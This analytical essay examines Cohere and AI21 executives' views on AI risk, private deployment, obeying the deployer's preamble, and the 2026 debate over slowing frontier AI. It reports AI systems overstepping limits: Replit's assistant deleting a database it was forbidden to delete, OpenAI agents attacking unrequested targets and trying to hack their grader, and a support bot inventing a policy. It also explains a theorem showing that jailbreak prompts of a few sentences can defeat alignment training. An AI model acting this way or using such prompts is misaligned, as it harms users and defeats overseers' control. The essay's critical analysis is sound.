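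### Dumb and dangerous

Shoham's contrast between an AI that is too dumb and one that is too smart works well for agents that fail by mistake. In an article for Calcalist, *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*, he described how the automated support for Cursor, a programming tool, told customers that they could use it on only one device, a policy the software had invented. Rabanser's group describes a worse case, in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. An agent doesn't have to be clever to do serious damage if it can delete things. Better checks, narrower permissions and a system that can answer "I'm not sure", as Shoham says Maestro can, would make such accidents less likely.

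Suppose a hospital tells a capable agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent removes every patient who misses a single phone call. It does this without error on every run, however the manager phrases the instruction, and it accurately predicts that the list will get shorter. Maestro would give the result a full score, because the list is shorter and nobody wrote down a requirement to keep sick people on it. Greater reliability would only lead the agent to remove more of these patients.

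Shoham came close to describing this problem in the same article. He imagined his agent asking for travel quotes from another agent, which worked for a travel agency that favoured one airline. The other agent could do its job perfectly and he would still get a poor deal. He proposed contracts and better incentives, which are a different kind of solution from error checking.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes will be the more common problem. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, which repeats, and variance, which changes between attempts. Variance made up a larger share of the errors the longer the models reasoned or acted. The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues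 a wrong goal. This is good support for Shoham, though the models date from 2025 and the tasks had clear right answers.

In the same study, correcting errors by averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias, which is the error that repeats from one answer to the next. If a system's error is nine-tenths variance and one-tenth bias, averaging nine answers cuts the total by 80% but raises bias's share to half. Hägele and colleagues worry that, as models improve, bias will come to dominate if developers have specified the training goal badly.

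Some reliability tools would also help when an agent has a bad goal. A manager who read the agent's log might notice the missing patients, and a fixed rule could stop the agent from removing anyone without approval. But someone has to read the log or think of the rule in advance, and the extinction argument is about systems that have learned to get around both logs and rules.

Unreliability also partly protects people from an agent with a harmful aim. If the agent got each step of a hundred-step plan right 95% of the time, the plan would succeed about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. An agent that could notice its mistakes and try again would do better in both cases, and AI21 and its competitors are trying to teach their systems to notice mistakes. If they succeed, systems being "too dumb" will no longer be a reason to think a takeover unlikely.

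## Privacy, misuse and obedience to the deployer

Gomez, Frosst and Shoham accept that some people will deliberately use AI to do harm, and the kinds of misuse they name have become much more serious since 2023. Cohere specialises in deploying its models privately for customers, so it cannot see most of what those customers do with them.

### From bot farms to bioweapons

In 2023 Gomez was mainly worried about persuasion. Mollman reported his fear that "bot farms" could fill social media with fake accounts and repeat one message until everyone seemed to agree with it. He argued that real people would then start to believe it "because we're herd animals". He wanted the big platforms to check that their users were human, so that people could filter out unverified accounts. He gave Elon Musk some credit for trying this at Twitter with paid blue ticks, though he thought the tick could perhaps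 be free to anyone who uploaded a driving licence. According to Romanska, three years later Frosst also wanted platforms to verify their users, provided they protected people's privacy.

Shoham was more concerned about trust. He told Globes in March 2025 that liberal democracy depends on a layer of information that AI was helping to erode, because more and more of what people see is "not innocent". Cloned voices and faces frightened him most, since people have always recognised one another by voice and face. Unlike a fake account, which usually belongs to a stranger, a cloned voice can be that of someone the victim is used to obeying. Rhodes (2026) mentions in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that Houthi rebels in Yemen used AI to imitate an opposing commander and order his troops to retreat.

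By September 2026 Gomez was talking about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In his essay for Cohere he pointed out that a model able to find weaknesses in a company's own code can also find them in someone else's. A developer therefore can't simply remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one.

Many accounts of catastrophic risk include both dangers, so the disagreement is narrower than it was in 2023. Gomez still rejects the idea of an AI that turns on humanity by itself.

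The newer worries also make early detection more important, because nobody can recall a released pathogen, whereas a platform can delete fake accounts even after they have started to spread a message. Someone has to notice the attempt before the release, perhaps while the would-be attacker is still asking a model for help.

### The 2022 principles

On 2 June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, Cohere, AI21 and OpenAI published a short set of principles for companies that provide language models. *Joint recommendation for language model deployment* gives these companies most of the responsibility for noticing and preventing misuse. It recommends that they forbid uses that cause material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking grass-roots support). The bot farms that Gomez raised in the Financial Times a year later are a form of astroturfing, so his company had already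 identified the problem.

The three companies also said that providers should enforce their rules, and suggested limiting how fast customers can send requests, filtering content, approving each application before launch, and monitoring for unusual activity. To reduce accidental harm, they wanted providers to test models thoroughly and publish the models' known weaknesses. The last group of principles, on working with others, covered building diverse teams, sharing lessons about misuse, and treating the workers who review a model's outputs with respect.

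Anthropic, Google and Microsoft wrote statements supporting OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). Percy Liang, who directed a Stanford centre for research on such models, welcomed the principles as a first step but wanted more voices from universities, industry and civil society. The principles include no deadlines, outside audits or penalties, and do not mention extinction, weapons or loss of control.

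The three companies based their principles on experience with models that they ran on their own machines and let customers use over the internet. A provider that runs its own models can see how customers use them and learn from it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published three months earlier, reported that misuse often took "different forms than we feared most". The companies hoped the principles would also suit other arrangements, including models used inside a customer's organisation, but a provider can't watch for misuse there if it can't see how the models are used.

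### How private deployment works

For a private deployment, Cohere packages the model and the programs it needs in a container, a bundle that runs the same way on any suitable machine. The customer uses a licence to download the container, copies it to its own systems, connects it to its documents and gives its staff access. The customer can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, on its own data.

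Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes two kinds of private deployment. A customer can buy its own servers and graphics chips and keep them on its premises, or rent a closed-off part of a cloud company's data centre, known as a virtual private cloud. Cohere considers the rented version somewhat less secure. On its own premises, a customer can also physically separate the system from all outside networks, which is known as an air gap.

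| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What Cohere sees of prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's hosted service | Cohere | It logs them and normally deletes them after 30 days |
| Hosted service with "zero data retention" | Cohere | It processes them but keeps no log |
| Another company's cloud AI service | The cloud company | Nothing |
| Virtual private cloud | The customer, on rented machines | Nothing |
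| The customer's premises | The customer | Nothing |

Cohere's *Private deployments* promises customers that the company has "zero access to the data you process". On its page of data commitments, Cohere says it may still receive some usage data from private deployments if the contract allows it, such as how often people use the model and how much text they enter. These data could reveal a surge in activity but not what anyone was asking for.

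Customers gain privacy when Cohere never receives their prompts. A hospital can search patient records, or a bank can search customer accounts, without trusting an outside company to keep the prompts safe. A hacker who broke into Cohere would not find the prompts there, and a court could not order Cohere to hand them over.

The customer also gains protection against losing access to the model. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone, according to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, which also reported the order. The models returned on 1 July. Frosst told BetaKit that technology from a single country that sometimes cuts off access is "not a foundation you can build on". Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and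 regulation at Oxford, told Fortune (2026) that people had always known about their dependence on American technology but had "never really felt" it.

A privately deployed model is much harder for outsiders to turn off. According to Cohere's *Deploying Models in Private Environments*, customers can copy the container freely within their own systems and run it with no network connection. Cohere could go to court or withhold updates, but it can't send a command to a machine that is cut off from outside networks. An expiry date in the software would be one way around this, though Cohere doesn't mention one in the guide.

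Fortune (2026) reports that Gomez wants democracies to own or at least partly control their critical AI rather than rent it from a few foreign companies. If no outsider can switch off a model, that is an advantage when the main threat is a foreign government, but a disadvantage when the customer is the threat or doesn't notice that the model has started doing something dangerous. An air gap helps in that last case because a model without a network connection has few ways to copy itself elsewhere.

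### Who can detect misuse

Cohere monitors its hosted service for misuse. Its safety staff can read suspicious prompts and keep them for longer than 30 days, and the company can close the accounts of people who abuse the service. It can also compare activity across customers. For example, a criminal might split an attack into five questions and ask each one through a different firm that uses Cohere. Each firm would see a harmless question, and only Cohere would have a chance of connecting them.

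Cohere says that when it keeps no log of prompts, it "cannot monitor for misuse/abuse of our services in the same way". It therefore offers zero data retention only to businesses that make extra promises about how they will use the service. Private deployment limits monitoring further, because the prompts never reach Cohere.

These customers then have to do the monitoring themselves. In its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, Cohere (2025) says it works with them to make sure they understand that responsibility. It also gives them some of the tools, since its North platform came with access controls and audit trails, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *Cohere launches North for secure AI agent deployment*. A bank already watches its staff for fraud, has strong legal reasons to do so, and knows better than Cohere which requests are normal for each department. It may well be better placed than Cohere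 to catch ordinary misuse of a model by an employee.

But the bank has no reason to report its own misuse of the model. If the organisation's leaders are responsible for the misuse, they control the logs and the people who read them. Rhodes mentions that Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists from using Claude for what could have been work on biological weapons. A provider that could not see the work would have had to rely on someone in the laboratory to report it.

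Private deployment therefore makes sense for customers such as hospitals and banks, which have sensitive data and are already under outside supervision. The case for it is weaker when the customer is secretive and the model could give serious help with a weapon. Gomez has not explained how a company that can't read the prompts should detect the biological misuse he now worries about.

### "And that's it"

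Frosst gave his own account of safety to the trainees at CIFAR's AI safety school in June 2026. "Models should do what they're told in the preamble. And that's it," he said, in the interview that Romanska wrote up. "Preamble" is Cohere's word for a system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer, an organisation such as a bank or a ministry, gives a model before anyone uses it. Frosst did not think developers could make a model safe by building their own norms into its training, and thought they should train it to follow the preamble as closely as possible and let the deployer put the norms there.

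There are good reasons for this. Norms differ between countries and change over time, and there seems little reason for engineers in Toronto or San Francisco to set them for a newspaper in Seoul. A manager can also read a preamble in a few minutes and correct it the same afternoon, whereas nobody can yet reliably read a model's values from the numbers inside it.

Frosst's approach might even reduce one danger that he considers unrealistic. A model whose only goal was to follow its deployer's instructions would have no other aim to protect, and it would let people switch it off when they asked. Such a model is hard to produce because a model can score well in training without having learned to obey. Frosst's instruction to train models to follow the preamble "as much as possible" describes the goal but does not solve this problem.

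Obedience is also a norm that a developer has to train into a model, so the choice is between training it to obey and training it to obey within limits. Frosst's remarks at a public event may not be his full view, and he might accept a few such limits if pressed.

### A security agency, a fraudster and a pharmacy

Frosst gave the example of hacking. A private business would want to stop a model from helping anyone break into its internal network, but a national security agency might need that ability to test its defences. Such agencies are a market for Cohere. Cohere (2025) described defence and intelligence services as early adopters of AI when it announced a partnership to reach allied governments.

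His rule works well in this example as long as everyone is honest. The bank's preamble forbids hacking, the agency's preamble allows it, and Cohere can sell both the same model. If Cohere had trained the model never to write hacking code, the agency would need a different model.

The weakness of this approach is that the bank has the agency's tool with a written instruction not to use it. An employee who got around the instruction could do anything with the model that the agency can. The model also can't check who wrote its preamble, so a thief who copied the model could write a preamble claiming to be a security agency. Cohere could prevent this by training a separate model for the agency and controlling who receives it, but then training would build a norm into the bank's model, which Frosst wanted to avoid.

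Microsoft takes a middle course with its Copilot assistant. An organisation can relax the filters on harmful content for a chosen group of staff, such as criminal investigators or social workers, who can then discuss subjects like violent crime with Copilot. But nobody can turn off certain core protections, including those on biosecurity.

A malicious deployer is a harder case for Frosst. Suppose a gang sets up a company, buys a model and writes a preamble telling it to befriend lonely pensioners and ask them for money. A model that does only what its preamble says will comply. Its obedience makes it dangerous here, and more reliable obedience would make it more dangerous. In *Here’s how we’re all going to die*, Smith (2026) imagines an extreme version, an extinction that begins with a vengeful person and a model that faithfully follows instructions.

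Frosst could reply that the seller should refuse such customers, and that the gang could download an open-weight model anyway. Both points have some force, since screening buyers works better for a company with a few hundred large customers than for one with a billion users, and a fraudster doesn't need the best model on the market. But someone trying to make a weapon might need the best model. Screening also fails when a respectable customer later changes its plans or hires someone who misuses the model, and in a private deployment the seller would probably not find out.

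A well-meaning deployer can also write instructions badly. Suppose a pharmacy's preamble reads, "Answer every question about our medicines fully," and a customer who sounds desperate asks what dose would be fatal. Taken literally, the preamble requires an answer. Almost any pharmacist would say the instruction wasn't meant that way, but to work that out, the model must have learned in training some idea of what pharmacists care about.

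The pharmacy could add rules about overdoses, children and so on, but no one can list every situation in advance. Frosst's approach therefore needs a model with enough good sense to interpret the preamble. Such a model already has norms, whether its developer chose them or left them to be set by the training text.

### What Cohere's models do in practice

Cohere partly follows Frosst's rule. Its *Safety Modes* describes a setting that lets customers choose how cautious a model should be, which works by adding safety instructions to the prompt. If a user asks for gory details of how people died of the plague, a model in "strict" mode refuses and one in "contextual" mode answers, and a school could reasonably want either.

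But Cohere builds in some protections that customers can't adjust, including one against content that endangers children. Customers could turn the safety modes off on its older models, but they can't on Command R7B, released in late 2024, or on later models. When these newer models search documents or use tools, only the contextual mode is available.

So Cohere does not leave everything to the deployer, and it probably shouldn't, since few people would want a model to produce child abuse material because a preamble told it to. Once Frosst accepts that exception, he has to explain why the list should end there and not include, for example, help with biological weapons. Cultural differences are a poor reason for leaving those out, since hardly any society approves of using them.

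### The theorem Shashua co-wrote

Frosst's view also depends on whether a model keeps following its preamble when a user tries to get round it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a preamble can't stop every possible user from doing so. Yoav Levine, who wrote the paper with Shashua and others, worked at AI21.

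The researchers begin by treating a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one badly behaved. They write this as *P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊, where *P*₋ is the badly behaved source and *α* is its share of the mixture before anyone types a prompt. Safety training makes *α* very small, but the researchers assume it stays above zero because the model learned from a great deal of human writing, some of it vile.

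They also assume that the two sources remain different enough to tell apart. Each new sentence in a prompt is then evidence about which source the text comes from, and the model adjusts the weight it gives each source. The number *β* measures how much evidence a sentence typically carries. Finally, they suppose that every sentence has a true score for behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and that the bad source scores below zero on average whatever the prompt.

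Suppose the bad source starts with odds of one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt multiplies those odds by 100. After three sentences the odds are even, and after five they are 10,000 to one in favour of the bad source. If better training had cut the starting odds to one in a billion, a person would need only one or two more sentences to reach the same odds.

The theorem states that for any *α* above zero, some prompt will bring the model's average score to within a small margin *ε* of the bad source's level or below it. The prompt needs at most (1/*β*)(ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4) sentences. The researchers estimated from experiments on Meta's LLaMA models that ln(1/*α*) could be between 18 and 30 and *β* between 5 and 20. With a margin of 0.1, those estimates give a maximum length of two to seven sentences.

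A second theorem deals with preambles, which are standing instructions to behave well. A preamble gives the good source a head start, so overcoming it takes a longer prompt, but the extra length is limited. It grows roughly in proportion to the preamble's length, and the researchers estimate that each sentence of preamble requires between one and a half and three extra sentences. When they tested the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, its default instructions delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence.

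Two other safeguards have similar limits in the theory. A model's own refusals become part of the conversation and make good behaviour more likely, so a user has to write more to overcome them. A developer can also have the model write several answers and pick the best, but the length of the prompt needed to defeat this safeguard grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

The proof assumes that a language model is a mix of two sources, one good and one bad, and a real model may not divide so neatly. The researchers could not extract a bad source from Llama 2, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The results fitted the theory, but the test used an old model and covered only two traits, agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, and it doesn't establish how easily an attacker would find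 the right prompt. It also doesn't apply if training removes a behaviour completely, or if something outside the model blocks the bad answer.

Training a model to put its preamble above everything else would probably make it much harder to mislead, as Frosst might argue, but a long enough prompt would still succeed as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. The theorem is a problem for his opponents too, because it also applies to norms that a developer has trained into a model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that the usual safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out on purpose.

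Deployers can use the preamble to guide honest users, but they need other safeguards against dishonest ones. The bank in Frosst's example should not count on the preamble to keep its staff from getting hacking tools. It could limit how much text people can enter, check answers with a separate filter, restrict which systems the model can reach, and keep and review logs. In a private deployment, the bank has to run all of these safeguards itself. Fine-tuning also needs care, because the researchers' badly behaved copy of Llama 2 began as a model with safety training.

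### Cohere's 2025 framework

On 11 February 2025, Cohere (2025) announced its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, which describes how the company manages risk and was part of several industry commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the framework among twelve such policies from AI developers. Cohere's framework differs from the approach it describes as common elsewhere in the industry, in which a company names dangerous abilities in advance and decides what level of each would be unacceptable.

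In its framework, Cohere divides the risks from its models into malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use. It judges how likely and how severe each harm would be in the settings where customers use the models.

| Harm | Cause | Likelihood in business use | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, as when a model summarizes job applicants' CVs | Accident | High | High |
| Insecure code | Accident | Medium to high | Medium to high |
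| Child sexual abuse material | Malice | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Malice | Low | High to very high |

The ranking makes sense for an insurance company whose staff summarize documents. Cohere justifies both low ratings by saying that businesses usually control what employees may do with company tools. It acknowledges that a consumer chatbot would carry different risks. The risks would also differ at Frosst's security agency, where writing code to break into computers might be someone's job.

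Cohere sets aside the risks that the industry calls catastrophic, such as nuclear and radiological weapons, autonomy, and self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself). It says these deserve consideration, but that research on how likely they are is immature and often lacks a clear account of how the harm would come about. It argues that studies of biological risk cover mainly access to information, leave out the other steps in making a weapon, and do not systematically compare a model with an ordinary internet search. Cohere prefers to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

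The framework therefore sets no threshold for loss of control. The closest item is "excessive agency", which appears in a long list of risks to manage after release. Some of the security measures Cohere designed to protect data would still help against loss of control, such as barriers that stop a model from making unexpected network connections.

Cohere's "bright line" for releasing a model is that tests show no significant decline from earlier versions. Its chief scientist makes the final decision. This standard should catch a new model that has become more biased or easier to break into. It could miss one that behaves as well as its predecessor but is much better at something dangerous, because a new ability isn't a decline and the tests may not cover it.

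Gomez's remarks at All In fit awkwardly with the framework. In February 2025 his company thought research on biological risk was too immature for it to set thresholds. Nineteen months later, according to Be Giant, he told the audience that the biological threat was measurable. Both statements could be true, since testing may have improved in between. But then Cohere's own rule would bring biological weapons into its framework, and probably some precursors of loss of control too, such as the ability to break into protected networks, which testers can now measure. Cohere's models may be too weak for any of this to matter yet, but the company would need to test them for these abilities to find out.

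## The claim that safety warnings serve the largest AI companies

In September 2026 Gomez shifted his argument from how dangerous AI is to who would police it. One day after the head of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down, he accused the largest laboratories of using fear to gain control over the rules for everyone else. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage.

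### A resignation, an estimate and an essay

A few days before that request, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Gomez soon dismissed figures of this sort as guesswork. Coxon's and Hubinger's remarks both appear in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post hostile to Anthropic.

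On Saturday 12 September the company's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared research on such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

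Two things had changed his mind. Since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, and he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but he expected a more capable swarm with the same faults to do far more.

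Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', so that they could check whether it kept its safety promises and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and Amodei wanted governments to require it of other frontier companies. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

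The second step raised a legal problem because competition law restricts agreements between rival companies. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also wrote that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

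Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the merged SpaceX and xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Trent reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. These men seldom support one another in public. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) points out that Musk calls Altman "Scam Altman", and that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast.

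President Trump, however, rejected the idea as a gift to China and, on 14 September, called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy", according to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). The same day, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

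### Gomez's argument

Gomez published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September, before Altman said that OpenAI would go ahead without an exemption. His argument has roughly four parts:

1. A handful of dominant companies in Silicon Valley want to write the safety standards for the whole world, decide how fast the technology advances, and bend competition law to do it.
2. They justify this with fear, and protecting the public is a pretext.
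3. Governments have given a few firms this kind of privileged position before, and the public paid for it.
4. Governments should therefore refuse, and standards should come from scientific evidence, with more people taking part in writing them.

This argument does not depend on AI being safe. The more dangerous AI is, the more it matters whether the people in charge of the standards deserve that power. Gomez writes that he does not downplay the risks, and someone who fears extinction could accept all of the argument except the word "pretext".

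Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made the same comparison in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026), though he also called coordinating on safety "a very hard problem". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse but still wanted safety talks to go ahead under a different structure.

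Gomez supports the third part of his argument with two historical episodes. He writes in his essay for Cohere that in 1975 the American Securities and Exchange Commission, which needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, gave three rating agencies official status but never published criteria by which another firm could earn it. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities that helped cause the financial crisis.

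This is broadly right, although the Commission recognised several more agencies in the meantime, and mergers brought the number back to three. The lesson is less clear than Gomez suggests. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that the two biggest agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative as the third, Fitch, took a larger share of the market. A company that pays for its own rating can shop around for a favourable one. If AI companies could choose their evaluators in the same way, having more evaluators might make the problem worse.

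His other example is Europe's Motor Vehicle Block Exemption of 1985, which excused car manufacturers from some competition rules. The manufacturers had argued that cars were so complicated and dangerous that the manufacturer should decide who was fit to sell and repair them. The exemption let a manufacturer limit the number of its dealers and give each a territory. As with the AI proposal, safety was the justification for giving established companies more control.

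But the exemption covered agreements between a manufacturer and its own dealers. It didn't allow Volkswagen and Renault to agree on how quickly to improve their engines. Competition authorities usually treat agreements between direct rivals much more severely, so Amodei's second step is a bolder request than the car makers'. The potential benefit is also larger if he is right about the danger.

### What "evidenced standards" would mean

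Gomez sums up his alternative in the essay's subtitle, "AI Needs Evidenced Standards, Not A Cartel". He made the same case publicly over the next few days. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) quotes him objecting to leaving safety to a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley". Kervin (2026) reports in *AI companies need to show their work* that he also made his case to government officials who shared a panel with him at All In, the Montreal conference.

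Few people would defend standards without evidence, but there isn't yet much evidence of the right kind about loss of control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science as nascent. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on alignment tests, they can't easily tell whether training has just taught it to game them.

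A regulator who wants evidence therefore has to decide what companies may do while it is missing. Drug companies must show that a new drug is safe enough before they sell it, while most software companies may sell a product until someone shows that it does harm. "Evidenced standards" could mean either rule. Amodei wants frontier companies to take the time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, which is closer to the rule for drugs. If Gomez wants the same, he and Amodei disagree only about who should confirm that the models are safe. If he would let developers continue until someone has proof of danger, they also disagree about how much risk to accept, and breaking up the supposed cartel would not settle that.

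### True warnings that pay

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Trent calls existential risk the company's marketing department, since describing a product as powerful enough to end civilisation also advertises it. But a warning can be both profitable and true, and checking whether this one is true requires evidence about AI itself.

Some facts fit badly with the idea that the warnings are a pretext. Coxon gave up a job to deliver the warning. OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face, even if Anthropic stood to gain from mentioning it. Anthropic had also raised the question of antitrust law before the run-up to its share sale. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes an earlier request from the company for regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation on safety existing law allows. And Amodei's writing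 is hopeful in places. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei keeps opening with AI's wonderful potential and asserts that things can turn out well instead of arguing for it.

Dave Karpf, an academic who has spent years critiquing the manifestos of technology executives, thinks Amodei means what he says. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that this hardly matters because Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. His evidence is that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale and that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. Karpf's argument is better than Gomez's because it reaches much the same conclusion without having to show that anyone is lying.

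The agreement between Amodei, Altman and Musk does not prove that they are sincere, even though they dislike each other so much. The members of a cartel are also rivals, and they cooperate because it benefits them all.

An agreement between companies to delay for safety is hard to tell apart from an agreement to raise prices, because companies have the same reason to make either one. Suppose two laboratories both believe that three more months of testing would make their next model safer. If only one waits, it loses $5 billion in sales to the other, but if both wait, neither loses anything. So neither will wait without a promise from the other. Two shops that want to raise their prices also need a deal, because a shop that raises them alone loses its customers. The deals differ in their effect on everybody else, who get a safer model from the first and higher prices from the second.

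An agreement to slow AI could easily both improve safety and benefit the leading companies. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This would let the two laboratories escape their dilemma, but a company in the lead would also want it, because every company would keep its position.

The cartel charge is odd, though, because companies outside a cartel usually benefit from it. When the big oil producers cut their output, a small producer sells all its oil at the higher price. Similarly, if the four leading AI companies slowed down and a smaller one didn't, the smaller one could catch up. A slowdown would hurt small companies only if it applied to them too, or if every competitor had to pay to meet the leaders' safety standards.

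### Who writes the rules and who has to follow them

Gomez's claim in September about who would write the rules was well supported. Under Amodei's second step, the companies would set the common standards, even if governments helped. Three months earlier, AI executives had made a similar offer to G7 leaders, to share some oversight work with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the resulting standards are enforceable.

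Companies often have to help write technical rules, since they know the most about the technology. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, studied how the European Union handles this under its AI legislation. The EU has strong reasons to leave the details to private standards bodies, but those details are too politically sensitive for it to give up control. The European Commission therefore uses both formal powers and informal pressure to influence how those bodies work and what they produce. This suggests that a government can let an industry draft technical rules and still keep some control over them, but only if it has the means to do so and uses them.

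Amodei has also asked for binding law, which an ordinary cartel would try to avoid. In June 2026 he proposed regulating frontier models much as the American aviation authority regulates aircraft, with mandatory technical testing. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Legislators would decide the law's contents, and courts would interpret it. This weakens both Gomez's charge and Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself.

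Another of Karpf's complaints remains valid. He thinks Amodei wants governments to make everyone do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic very little and its competitors rather more. It might still be a good law if the practices are good, but Anthropic is a poor judge of that.

Anthropic supported SB 53, a California transparency law that exempts start-ups training modest models. The law applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's support for it is therefore evidence against the claim that the company wants to burden smaller competitors with paperwork.

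However, exemptions can weaken over time. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in four years. A threshold based only on the number of calculations would then cover companies that legislators did not have in mind when they set it. A revenue threshold would keep smaller companies exempt for longer. The risk of capture therefore depends partly on the thresholds in whatever law comes out of Amodei's five principles, and on who has the power to change them.

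Amodei had answered the charge of regulatory capture before his September essay. In August the investor David Sacks accused him of wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see capture in all regulation, while people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple and said it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". He added that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage. SB 53 supports that claim, but his wish for frontier companies to agree among themselves on how fast to go is harder to reconcile with it.

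Research on regulatory capture in AI suggests that Gomez is worried about the less common kind. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that companies would use their influence to get weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Only the last resembles Gomez's complaint. But 15 of the 17 named agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence, and persuading governments that extinction is the problem to solve would be a clear case of it. The sample was small, and the interviews took place well before the warnings of September 2026.

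### Whether outsiders can check

The public could more easily tell a safety measure from a cartel if evaluators could see what the laboratories were doing with the extra time from a slowdown. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down and compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

Karpf thinks the comparison fails, because banks admit supervisors only when the state forces them to and can fine them heavily. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works in its offices, does similar work and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may be reluctant to annoy a future employer. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

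Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so he and Karpf are closer on this point than Karpf acknowledges. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the non-profit that tests AI agents, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Most companies in any industry let outsiders see less. But until a law requires the arrangement, it is voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw the access.

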